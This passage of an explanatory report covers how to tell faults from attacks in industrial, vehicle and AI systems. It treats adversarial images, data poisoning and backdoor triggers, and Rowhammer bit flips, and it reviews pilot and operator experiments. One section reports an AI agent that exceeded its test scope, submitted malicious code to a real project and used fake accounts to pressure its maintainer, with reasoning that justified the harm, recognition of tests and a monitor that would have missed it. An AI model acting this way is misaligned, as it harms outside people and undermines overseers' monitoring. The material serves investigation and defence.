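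For 95% of "attack" labels to be right when 2% of anomalies are attacks, the classifier could mislabel only about one fault in 1,000 as an attack. Even if the classifier made no mistakes, a test would need roughly 3,000 independent faults to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, and the water testbed had nine.

Combining two tests may be more practical. An "attack" label from the 95% classifier multiplies the odds of an attack by 19, from 1 to 49 to 19 to 49. If a second test with the same error rates also indicates an attack, the odds rise to 361 to 49, a probability of about 88%. This calculation holds only if the two tests err independently. Two classifiers that use the same voltage readings would often be wrong together, but a test based on voltage readings and one based on records of who entered the substation probably would not.

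## Tests on AI models: corrupted inputs, hardware errors, poisoned data and learned behaviour

The laboratory tests above covered problems in the plant and its network. When an AI model runs the plant, a wrong output can also originate in the model. The cause may be its input, the hardware it runs on, its training data, or something it learned from good data. Accidents and attacks that affect inputs, hardware or training data can look almost the same, and different tests help in each case.

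### Natural corruption and adversarial input

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a model get it wrong. Dirt, fog and sensor noise also alter images, often far more visibly, but they are not designed to mislead the model. A simplified calculation shows why a change too small to see can fool a model that copes with ordinary noise. Suppose a network's score for the correct answer were a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights that all have size w but differ in sign. An attacker who changes each value by ε can make every change lower the score, by nεw in total. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only √n × εw. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker's changes shift the score about 388 times as far. Real networks are not weighted sums, so the calculation explains the effect only roughly.

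A prediction that depends on such a finely tuned pattern often changes after a slight alteration to the image. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a score based on this. They make six altered copies of each image (slightly rotated, brightened, blurred and so on) and run the model on each. The score is the average of two numbers: the share of copies that keep the original label, and one minus the average change in the model's confidence. If four of the six copies keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.67 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.78.

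The table gives results for 14 image classifiers. Each number is the probability that a random abnormal image looks more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 2 or 8 steps out of 255.

| Sign of trouble | Attack, 2 steps | Attack, 8 steps | Photos of house numbers | Photos of unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
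| Low consistency | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Low confidence | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Large change in the network's internal features | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Low consistency detects attacked images and harmless photos of house numbers about equally well, so an alarm based on it alone doesn't distinguish between them. Confidence helps separate them because it is low for unfamiliar images, while the attack makes the model more confident than usual in its wrong answer. Low consistency combined with high confidence therefore points towards an attack.

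This rule is unreliable when images contain ordinary noise, because a noisy camera can produce the same combination of high confidence and an unstable label as an attack. On images with added noise, the classifiers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points on average, and a slight blur was the best single way to expose the errors. Kalita and Singh explain that blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer caused by the noise is likely to change.

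An attacker can also design the altered image to stay stable. With changes of up to 4 steps, this lowered the consistency score's detection result from 0.81 to 0.09, but the attack fooled the classifier only 6% of the time instead of 98%. A milder version lowered the detection result to 0.67 and still fooled the classifier 70% of the time, which may suit an attacker better. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger attacks of this kind.

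Detectors trained on examples of attacks do much better. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) reads an image model's internal features and raises an alarm only if two tests agree, one using the average score of three small networks and the other a simpler, separately trained classifier. It caught all but one of 3,066 successful attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. A car's camera taking 30 images a second would take 100,000 in about 56 minutes, so even this false-alarm rate could be a nuisance. The attacks in the test were also designed to fool only the image model, not the detector.

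The false-alarm rate is guaranteed only for images from the same source as those used to set the threshold, so the guarantee no longer holds when a camera's lens gets dirty. Separating attacks from dirt requires a test that includes both, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) partly does this. It reports that its detector is 96.43% accurate on images with Gaussian noise, the random speckle of a poor sensor, and concludes that the detector does not mistake natural corruption for an attack. That conclusion seems too broad to draw from one kind of noise. The benchmark it uses also contains fog, snow and motion blur, which matter more for a car.

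### Attacks that look like wear

An attacker can also imitate natural damage. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, trained an image generator on 4,529 photos of damaged and undamaged traffic signs. They then searched for realistic patterns of cracks, rust, fading and dirt that would make a classifier misread a sign. On one set of signs, the average error rate of eight classifiers rose from 3.8% to 93.3%.

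Thirty-two people rated how realistic the images looked on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.66 for the artificial wear and 4.17 for real signs, compared with 2.17 for an attack that used laser patterns and 1.66 for one that used shadows. An inspector would probably mistake the altered sign for an old one. However, the 3.8% error rate is for unaltered signs, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the errors ordinary damage of the same severity would also have caused.

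Damage designed to fool one classifier worked less well against the other seven. It fooled them 28% to 41% of the time on average on the set of signs with the 93.3% error rate, and 45% to 64% on a second set. Natural wear isn't tailored to any one model. So if the car's model misreads a worn sign that several independently trained models read correctly, that is modest evidence of an attack. But a corrupted weight in the car's own model would produce the same disagreement.

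Both causes can also be present at once. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combined an altered stop sign with severe sun glare in one experiment and with fog and low light in another. In the glare experiment, the system failed to give reliable information within the safety margin. An investigator who found the glare in the recording might well never examine the sign.

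### Random hardware errors and induced bit flips

A hardware error can affect the model's stored weights or its activations, the intermediate values it computes for one input. *AFarePart* attributes errors in activations to noisy connections, dips in voltage and electromagnetic interference. Radiation can also flip bits, and Airbus suspected it in a 2025 case of corrupted flight-control data.

Running the same stored image again helps to tell an activation error from a weight error. An activation error normally affects one computation and disappears on the second run, while a wrong weight stays in memory and gives the same wrong answer until somebody reloads the model.

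An attacker can cause the same kind of error deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge and flip, even though the program never writes to them. *ROBBIN* (2026) studies how such flips can plant a hidden trigger in a model while it runs. It cites an earlier finding that only 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and the vulnerable cells differ from one device to the next. If an attack requires one particular bit to flip, the chance that the bit is in a vulnerable cell is therefore 1 in 2,000. For three particular bits, the chance is about 1 in 8 billion, unless the attacker can influence where the model is stored in memory.

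Earlier attack designs largely ignored this limit. *ROBBIN* points out that hammering the memory also flips bits the attacker did not choose, and one such flip in a weight's sign or exponent can wreck the model. An imprecise attack may therefore look like an ordinary memory failure, while an attack designed around a device's weak cells would be harder to notice.

An engineer can compare the weights in memory with a trusted copy and list the bits that differ. If six eight-bit weights have each had one bit flipped, and random errors strike all bits equally, the flipped bit would be the highest one in all six about once in 262,000 cases. But a broken data line in the memory hardware can also flip the same bit in many values, so this pattern alone doesn't prove an attack. It would help more to reload the model and check whether the errors return when no suspicious program is running. The most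 useful evidence would be a record of which programs were running and how often they accessed memory.

Engineers often check a model by the hash of its file on disk, but this check can't detect changes to the copy in memory, where a Rowhammer attack takes place. Restarting the system reloads the weights and destroys the evidence, so engineers should save the contents of memory first if it is safe to wait.

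### Mislabelled and poisoned training data

Training data often contain mistakes. The water-testbed recordings used to test CyPhERS, for example, placed one attack on a connection that did not exist. In data poisoning, someone inserts or changes examples so that the model learns something harmful.

The number of bad examples is a poor guide to whether they are accidental errors or deliberate poisoning. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photos of road signs have wrong labels, scattered at random. Most examples of every kind of sign are still correct, so the mistakes mostly reduce the model's accuracy a little. If an attacker instead adds the same small mark to 50 photos of "30" speed-limit signs and labels them all "70", only 0.5% of the labels are wrong. But every photo with the mark is labelled "70", so the model can learn to give that answer whenever the mark appears, while its accuracy on ordinary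 photos hardly changes.

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported on an experiment, run with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which suggested that poisoning may be easier than previously believed. 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger phrase in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. A developer therefore can't assume that a large amount of good data will dilute a small amount of bad data.

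A more useful test is whether the bad examples have something in common. Scattered errors suggest carelessness, while errors that share an unusual mark and the same wrong label suggest poisoning. But honest mistakes can also cluster. If one contractor misreads the instructions and mislabels every photo from a camera that stamps the date in the corner, the model may learn the date stamp as an unintended trigger.

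Tracing where the examples came from can help distinguish a misunderstanding from poisoning. If all the bad labels come from one contractor's first week, and that contractor made the same mistake on photos without the stamp, a misunderstanding is more likely. If they come from several new accounts that contributed nothing else, poisoning is more likely. This only works if the developer recorded the source of each example before training. Retraining the model without the suspect examples shows whether they caused the behaviour, but not what the contributor intended, and it may cost too much for a large model.

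### Distribution shift and hidden triggers

Distribution shift means that a model's inputs differ from its training data in some ordinary way, such as a new camera, another country's signs or a different mix of cases. Kalita and Singh found that it can cause stable, one-sided errors, rather than the hesitation and varied mistakes one might expect. Such errors can resemble the effect of a hidden trigger, which would be expected to produce one specific answer every time.

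In the training set of retinal scans, 47% showed healthy eyes and 8% showed drusen, a kind of deposit under the retina. In the test set, all four classes were equally common. The models recognized only 14% of the scans with drusen, and in one model that was examined closely, the wrong answers were as stable under small alterations as any others.

The models had learned that drusen were rare. Adding log(test-set frequency / training-set frequency) to each class's score can correct for this without retraining. The adjustment is log(0.25/0.08) = +1.14 for drusen and log(0.25/0.47) = −0.63 for healthy eyes. The correction raised the share of drusen that the models recognized from 14% to 53%.

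Kalita and Singh then produced the effect deliberately by removing 98% of the bird and cat photos from another training set. The new model recognized birds and cats only 9% of the time but kept its label on 82% of the altered copies. Correcting for class frequencies again removed much of the problem. The correction can therefore serve as a diagnostic test, since an error that shrinks when it is applied probably comes from the shift. An error caused by a trigger would be less likely to shrink.

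If investigators have an image that they think contains a trigger, they can cover one part of it at a time until the model's answer changes, then paste that part onto other images. If the model then reads every sign as a 70, that is strong evidence that the patch causes the error. It doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model, because the universal stickers described at the start of this report fooled a classifier without a planted trigger. Testing the patch on a model trained on different data can help distinguish the two, because a sticker that exploits a common weakness may work there too, but a planted trigger probably won't.

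Often nobody has an example of the trigger, so *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) searches the model for signs of one. It tests how easily slight changes to images unlike the training data make the model treat them as familiar. This tends to happen more easily in models with a hidden trigger. The test can reveal a suspicious model before an incident, but it doesn't show that the trigger caused a particular error.

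### From an alarm to a cause

Out-of-distribution detectors try to recognize any input unlike the training data. They usually reduce each input to one number, such as the model's confidence or the distance between its internal features and those of normal images. Like the size of a residual, this number can be abnormal for many reasons.

Researchers often count this breadth as an advantage. *TASTE* (2026) tests its detector on unfamiliar content, natural corruption, geometric distortion and adversarial attacks, and treats them all as kinds of distribution shift. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) uses one score for unfamiliar images, attacks and the model's ordinary mistakes. It also reports results for a rival detector trained on the same kind of corrupted images as those in the test, but treats them as an upper bound because in practice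 nobody can know in advance what kind of shift will occur. A detector meant to identify the cause would face the same difficulty, since it would need examples of each cause.

Further checks have to supply the missing information. The table shows what four of them would typically find if a car misread a speed limit, though real results will be less clear.

| Cause | Run the stored image again | Run the model on another camera's image | Compare weights in memory with a trusted copy | Trace the training data |
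|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | same error | correct answer | match | nothing unusual |
| Dirt or a sticker on the sign | same error | same error | match | nothing unusual |
| Passing error in a computation | correct answer | correct answer | match | nothing unusual |
| Flipped bits in the weights | same error | same error | mismatch | nothing unusual |
| Mislabelled or poisoned data | same error | same error | match | bad examples |
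| Learned behaviour without bad data | same error | same error | match | nothing unusual |

The checks narrow down where the error began, but most rows could still describe either an accident or an attack. A second camera helps only if it doesn't share the first one's problem. Two cameras behind the same muddy windscreen would give the same wrong answer. A radar would be unaffected by the mud, but it can't read a sign. Investigators also need each sensor's separate readings, because merging them can mask a faulty sensor and, according to *RACF* (2026), can spoil good measurements when one sensor becomes unreliable.

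A marked sign and a learned behaviour have identical results in the table. To tell them apart, an investigator has to change the situation, for instance by cleaning the sign, and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Behaviour that the model learned

Training reinforces whatever behaviour produces good results on the training tasks, so a model may learn to get those results in ways its developers did not want. If such behaviour causes harm, investigators looking for a fault or an intruder will find neither.

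One well-documented example comes from a software-only test of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cybersecurity test on 28 July 2026. One of the agents, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off some of its safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

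In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its written reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. One possible diagnosis was therefore that the model was acting on wrong information about who was real, which would make the incident closer to a data error.

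### Diagnosis by replay

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by rerunning the critical part of the task with different information. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited it and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the websites and tools, so nothing reached the real internet.

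The researchers first replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They ran each version 25 times. If wrong information had caused the attack, the attack rate should have fallen as the information improved.

Even with all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. The investigators also asked it about the situation separately from the task. With about four or more clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It could therefore draw the right conclusion when asked, but it did not act on that conclusion during the task.

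When given an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 runs, compared with all 25 without it. With so few runs, the true rate could be as low as about 89% without the instruction and anywhere from about 3% to 31% with it. These ranges are far apart, so the instruction clearly mattered. Three attacks despite a direct ban are still worrying, although Järviniemi and colleagues note that such a ban would normally appear in the user's or developer's instructions, not in a summary.

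The replay also makes a passing hardware error unlikely, because such an error would not recur in run after run. A hidden trigger planted by an outsider is harder to exclude this way, but similar behaviour appeared in models from more than one company. In a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8% and its Opus 5 in 1%. All the models faced the same scenarios, so the scenarios alone can't explain the difference, and much of the cause must lie in the models.

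Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its reasoning favoured conclusions that let it finish the task. They list 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the model made about whether the maintainer was real. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for example, the model cited a file in the project written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants.

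This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the replay. The maintainer was a real person, so a model arguing for that conclusion had good evidence to use and less need for bad arguments. A stronger test would include cases where the target was simulated, to see whether the errors still ran in the same direction. Järviniemi and colleagues also had no detailed information about the model's training, and they describe their evidence that training caused the behaviour as relatively indirect.

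Unlike a memory chip, a model may recognize that a replay is a test. In 89% of runs of the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often suspected a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended), so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models are safer or just better at recognizing tests. Mythos 5 suspected a test in only 2% of runs, so its results are easier to interpret.

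The same method could in principle work for an AI model that controls a pump or a vehicle. Investigators would need the exact version of the model, all its inputs, and a simulator that responds like the real equipment. They could then correct a doubtful sensor value and see whether the model still gave the harmful command. If it did, the value was probably not the main cause. Errors in the simulator would make the answer less certain, particularly if the equipment had been operating under unusual conditions.

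### When several causes combine

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents with more mixed causes, in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A false statement in the input, a configuration fault and the models' own behaviour therefore all contributed. Correcting the false statement might not have been enough, since true information made little difference in AISI's replay.

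Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and AISI's to a failure of operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Each cause needs a different fix. Blocking internet access would have prevented the harm in both cases, but the model would still have the same tendencies in its next task.

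The models' explanations can also delay detection. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitoring programs would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions appear justified. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test-run records, missed one of the four incidents. A later, wider search of about 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity.

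Replay is also slow. AISI noticed the data transfers on 28 July and published its diagnosis on 23 October, 87 days later.

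## Experiments with pilots and control-room operators

AISI's researchers took weeks to diagnose their model's behaviour, but a pilot whose instruments disagree may have less than a minute to respond. Several research teams have fed false signals to pilots, nuclear operators and air traffic controllers to see how they cope. Most participants noticed that something was wrong and kept the simulated aircraft or plant safe. They rarely suspected an attack unless somebody had told them to expect one.

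### False signals in the cockpit

*A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest of the cockpit experiments, which tested 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320. Each pilot flew a practice flight and then three flights of about 30 minutes, each with a different simulated radio attack.

Shortly before landing, one attack set off the terrain alarm, which signals the pilot to pull up. Another created collision alerts about aircraft that did not exist. Pilots must obey these alerts, which instruct them to climb or descend within seconds. The third attack replaced the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, with a beam that led to a point two kilometres too far along. This kept the aircraft 107 metres too high but set off no alarm.

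| False signal | First response | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain alarm | 20 aborted the landing, 10 landed | of the 20, 12 switched the system off and 8 landed with the alarm sounding |
| Collision alerts | all but one pilot obeyed the instructions | 15 reduced the system to traffic notices, 11 switched it off, 4 left it fully on |
| Glideslope | 26 aborted the landing, 4 corrected their height and landed | of the 26, 8 still used the same landing system for sideways guidance and 18 used another method |

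Pilots responded fastest to the terrain alarm. It sounded at 450 to 500 feet, and those who aborted the landing began to climb at an average height of 404 feet. At a normal rate of descent, they took roughly four to eight seconds to respond. Many said the response was automatic.

Pilots took much longer to conclude that an alarm was false. They obeyed an average of 4.5 collision-avoidance instructions before they turned the system down, although some said they normally get one a year at most. They doubted the alerts partly because the other aircraft behaved strangely and air traffic control could not see them.

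When the glideslope was false, pilots who aborted the landing did so at an average of 930 feet, just over a minute before touchdown. Many found the problem hard to identify until they could see the lights beside the runway, which show whether an aircraft is too high. The lights gave them an independent measurement, which therefore helped more than watching the false signal for longer. In fog, they might have had only seconds to use the lights.

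The terrain and collision systems were working as designed, but pilots switched them off in 23 of 60 flights (38%). *Safety vs. Security* (2019), an earlier report on the same 30 pilots, gives the same percentage. Repeated false alarms can make people ignore or disable a working system, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. After each of these two attacks, 29 of the 30 pilots felt at least some distrust of the system. Many also found the collision alerts so distracting that switching them off seemed less risky. That may have been reasonable, but it would have left them without instructions if a real aircraft had come too close.

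The experiment provides better evidence of how pilots handle attacks than of whether they can diagnose them. Most treated the attacks as faults, but Smith and colleagues do not report how many named an attack as the cause. That number would be hard to interpret anyway, because the pilots knew they had joined a study of aviation cybersecurity. No flight included a real malfunction with the same symptoms, so a pilot who called every problem an attack would have been right each time. The experiment therefore could not have measured how often pilots mistake a fault for an attack.

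Unlike on an ordinary flight, each pilot also flew without a second crew member, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by the set-up. All 30 faced the three attacks in the same order, so they may have been more suspicious by the last one. Smith and colleagues think prior knowledge would, if anything, have made the pilots more alert than usual.

### The effect of a warning

In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) told their 22 pilots that the experiment was about cockpit design, so as not to forewarn them. The pilots flew an approach to Munich by hand and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before a radio beacon. For half of them, the needle that points to the beacon swung round 8 nautical miles before the beacon, as if the aircraft had just passed over it. A pilot who trusted the needle would think that the turn was overdue. At an assumed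 speed of 180 knots, the false swing came 84 seconds before the correct turning point.

Each pilot made one test flight with a warning and one without, with one unrelated flight in between. The warning came from air traffic control, which said the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack" and allowed no further radio contact. For pilots whose needle worked normally, the warning was a false alarm. The table excludes one pilot who did not meet the entry requirements.

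| Situation | Average workload, from 0 to 100 | Pilots who turned too early |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no warning | 24 | 0 of 11 |
| No attack, false warning | 37 | 3 of 11 |
| Attack, no warning | 49 | 6 of 10 |
| Attack, correct warning | 42 | 3 of 10 |

The attack clearly misled pilots who had no warning. If the attack had made no difference, a split as uneven as 6 of 10 against 0 of 11 would occur by chance only about once in 250 experiments. The effect of the warning is much less certain. During an attack, warned pilots made three wrong turns and unwarned pilots made six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

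The effects on workload and trust were large. Gontar and colleagues measured them with partial eta-squared, roughly the share of the remaining variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. Values above 0.14 are usually considered large. The attack's effect was 0.21 for workload and 0.33 for trust in the aircraft's systems. Without a warning, average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.5 in normal flight and 4.0 under attack. The value for the combination of attack and warning was 0.42, which reflects the pattern in the table: a correct warning reduced workload and a false one raised it.

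A false warning drew pilots' eyes away from the instruments for speed, height and attitude, even though nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes for 25 seconds, starting at the point where the needle swung in the attack flights. Pilots spent 60% of their viewing time on these instruments in normal flight, 39% after a false warning and 35% during an attack without a warning. One false warning did not significantly reduce trust, though Gontar and colleagues expect that several would.

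At face value, correct warnings prevented 30 wrong turns per 100 flights and false ones caused 27, so warnings would have to be right about 48% of the time to do more good than harm. A classifier whose "attack" labels are right 28% of the time, as in the earlier base-rate example, would prevent about eight wrong turns per 100 warnings and cause about 20. These figures come from only a handful of pilots, so the 48% threshold is a rough guide.

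A better warning might change the balance. This one suggested that the aircraft's own systems were compromised, although the simulated attack was on a ground beacon. The pilots could not ask for details, and said afterwards that they wanted to know which components were affected and what the consequences might be. Gontar and colleagues recommend warnings that name the affected system and give the degree of certainty, but they did not test any.

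Differences between the groups also make the results less certain. The pilots under attack had an average of 6,063 flight hours, compared with 951 in the other group. Their greater experience might have helped them, but long use of autopilots can also weaken the manual skills this approach required. As in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, no pilot faced a genuine fault with the same symptom.

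### Nuclear, air traffic and power control rooms

Control-room experiments have been even smaller. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, observed one crew of two licensed operators in a reactor simulator over three days. In four of the scenarios, the reactor lost coolant while falsified indicators showed normal readings. The core had enough cooling every time, partly because automatic safety systems activated.

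The operators noticed that some indicators did not fit their actions, and in one scenario they joked that "it could be a cyber-attack." They spent the first day trying to work out what was wrong, then decided that this was unrealistic and followed their procedures. They explained that diagnosis normally waits until the plant is stable, when an incident response team takes over. Operators may therefore diagnose more in a laboratory than they would at work. One crew is far too few to show that false indicators are harmless.

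*Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a pilot study at the Halden laboratory in Norway that simulated an attack on a reactor's turbine pressure control. The attack raised the steam pressure and froze the pressure readings to hide the change. An operator detected the problem because they knew how the reactor normally behaves, but did not suspect an attack. When the researchers mentioned a possible cyberattack, the operator began to doubt other information as well.

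*The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) reports two later experiments. In one, eight nuclear operators each worked through four scenarios that could have been either technical failures or attacks, and were warned of a possible cyber incident before the last two. The warning made no significant difference to their workload, confidence or understanding of the situation, though eight people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. However, the four cybersecurity concerns that Nystad lists, from three operators, all came after the warning. It may have changed what the operators suspected without changing how well they thought they were coping.

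In the other experiment, five Norwegian air traffic controllers worked through increasingly strange scenarios in an online exercise. They did not suspect an attack when three aircraft showed clearly wrong altitudes. They suspected one only in the last scenario, where aircraft jumped back to earlier positions, a duplicate aircraft appeared and the intruders eventually put a message on the radar screen. The order of the scenarios makes this result hard to interpret, since the strange events the controllers had already seen may have made them suspicious.

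Once they suspected an attack, the controllers tried to enable the aircraft to land on their own. This makes sense because a fault in one display is weak evidence about the others, but an intruder who has altered one may have altered more. Diagnosing an attack can therefore change which instruments operators are willing to use, and a wrong diagnosis can lead them to reject good information.

Researchers have also studied power-grid dispatchers, but through interviews and observation instead of experiments. According to *Cybersecurity Awareness in the Power Grid* (2016), dispatchers have to respond so quickly that they initially have no time to look for signs of an attack, and detecting one involves several people in local and regional roles.

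### Why operators look for a fault first

Operators have seen many faults and few, if any, attacks. Nystad interviewed 20 nuclear operators and managers in the United States and Sweden, and most of the crews said they would first assume a technical failure. Where attacks are rare, this is usually the right guess. Some would reconsider if they saw several failures in unrelated systems or a mouse pointer moving by itself, but a careful attacker could avoid causing either.

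Gontar and colleagues explain the effect of expectations with a model from research on online deception. In this model, people notice something that contradicts their expectations, think of possible explanations, test each one and combine the results into a judgement. If they don't think of an attack, they won't test for one. The pilots whose needle swung had a familiar explanation, that they had flown past the beacon. More than half of them acted on it when they had no warning.

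Procedures work similarly because they start from symptoms. A nuclear procedure lists the readings to check and the actions that will bring the plant to a safe state, and operators can often follow it without knowing the cause. This helped the crews in the simulators. But procedures depend on correct readings, and Nystad warns that operators may follow them passively. An attacker who knows the procedure can also predict the response. For example, the false terrain alarm made two-thirds of the A320 pilots abort a safe landing.

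When no procedure fits, people have to invent a response, which is harder and produces more varied results. The A320 pilots had a standard response to a collision alert but no checklist for a stream of false ones. Some changed altitude or course to avoid the nonexistent aircraft, two returned to the departure airport, and most continued on their route. Smith and colleagues conclude that existing training helped the pilots keep flying safely but may not help them diagnose the cause of the alerts.

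### Operators who supervise automated systems

There seem to be few experiments in which operators must decide whether an AI system is faulty or under attack, and few tests of whether the system's explanations help them. The closest is probably *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019), in which people operated unmanned ground vehicles with the help of a "sentinel", a program that alerted them to possible trouble.

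When the sentinel gave no alert, operators still became suspicious, but they looked for more information and took longer to respond. Of their responses, 17.2% were less desirable and 21.9% showed too much reliance on the system. When the alert was false, 95.3% of the responses were highly desirable. The false warning in the Munich experiment did more harm, perhaps because those pilots were flying by hand and could not ask questions. A false alarm may do little harm if the operator has time and a way to check it.

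More recent work tests how people handle automation but doesn't ask them to look for an attacker. In one experiment in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), 33 people from a university's volunteer pool saw an AI detector that was perfect, one that missed people, and one that both missed people and raised false alarms. The experiment examined how people judge such errors, not whether they can find the cause.

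How alarms are presented can also affect how well people handle an ordinary fault. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), participants, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest scenario, a cooling failure set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The 23 participants whose system put the important alarms first failed less often than the 22 without this help (p = 0.034), although they set the cooling further from the recommended value. Error rates did not differ significantly in two easier scenarios.

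Amazu and colleagues made 31 statistical comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would probably have looked significant by chance. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen shortened the response time in the easiest scenario but did not significantly change how any of the scenarios ended. If prioritising alarms really does help, it could also give an operator more time to consider the possibility of an attack. But an attacker could also target the program that ranks the alarms and push the most important one to the bottom of the list.

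## Incidents in which the cause was first misjudged

Pilots and operators in a simulator can learn the true cause when the session ends, but after a real incident investigators have to work it out, and a wrong first explanation can last for months. Engineers have repaired equipment while an attacker was tampering with it, and officials have blamed foreign hackers for a worn-out pump. Most of the well-documented cases involve conventional control software, so they show how hard diagnosis can be but not how much harder an AI model would make it. Of the incidents below, only the one with driverless cars and school buses had an AI system in control.

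### Attacks that engineers took for faults

In early 2000, the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Its 142 pumping stations exchanged radio messages with a central computer. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms did not reach the computer, and stations lost contact with it. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the system had never recorded more than three or four faults a day until late January, when the number rose sharply.

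The control system was new, so faults were to be expected. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, cite the engineer in charge, Robert Stringfellow, who said it was easier at first to blame installation errors. The contractor, Hunter Watertech, reinstalled the software and checked the whole system. The stations' settings still kept changing in ways the system could not have produced automatically. Nobody could see where the changes came from because the system kept no log of its radio messages.

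A Hunter Watertech employee named Yager then began recording all the radio traffic. The messages corrupting the system seemed to come from pumping station 14. He went there, found the station working properly with no sign of tampering, and changed its identification number to 3. Genuine messages from the station would now carry the number 3, so any message from "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March, when the system malfunctioned again, Yager found he was communicating with a false station 14. He blocked it for a while, but the intruder switched to the number 1.

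The renumbering was a clever test because the two explanations predicted different results. A defective station would have kept sending bad messages under its new number, while an intruder who did not know about the change would have kept using the old one. Yager would probably have learned less from watching the original traffic, even for much longer.

By Idaho National Laboratory's dates, this diagnosis came about seven weeks after the first faults. The offences in the court case began on 9 February, so by that date the delay would be about five weeks. The attacks continued, and ten days after the diagnosis a pumping station overflowed and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. Police did not catch the attacker, Vitek Boden, until 23 April. He had been Hunter Watertech's site supervisor on the project, and the council had refused to hire him after he resigned. In his car, police found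 a two-way radio, a laptop and a pumping-station computer set to the same number the intruder had used that evening.

At his trial, Boden argued that malfunctions or employees' mistakes could have caused some of the messages. He pointed to three identical messages sent from different addresses on the same day. The prosecution attributed only one of them to him, and engineers testified that maintenance staff had generated the other two while trying to repair the damage. Repair work can therefore leave traces that look like the attack. An attack can also leave real faults behind. Here the problems compounded so much that the number of faults did not return to normal until October, six months after the last intrusion.

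Boden disguised his messages as those of a pumping station, and Stuxnet, the malware that attacked uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, caused damage that looked like mechanical wear. Iran took roughly 1,000 centrifuges out of service there around the end of 2009. They were a fragile type that often broke in normal use, so bad parts or poor assembly were plausible explanations. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* that the attack's planners had wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or their own incompetence. He also reported that no two attacks were exactly alike, which made a pattern harder to see.

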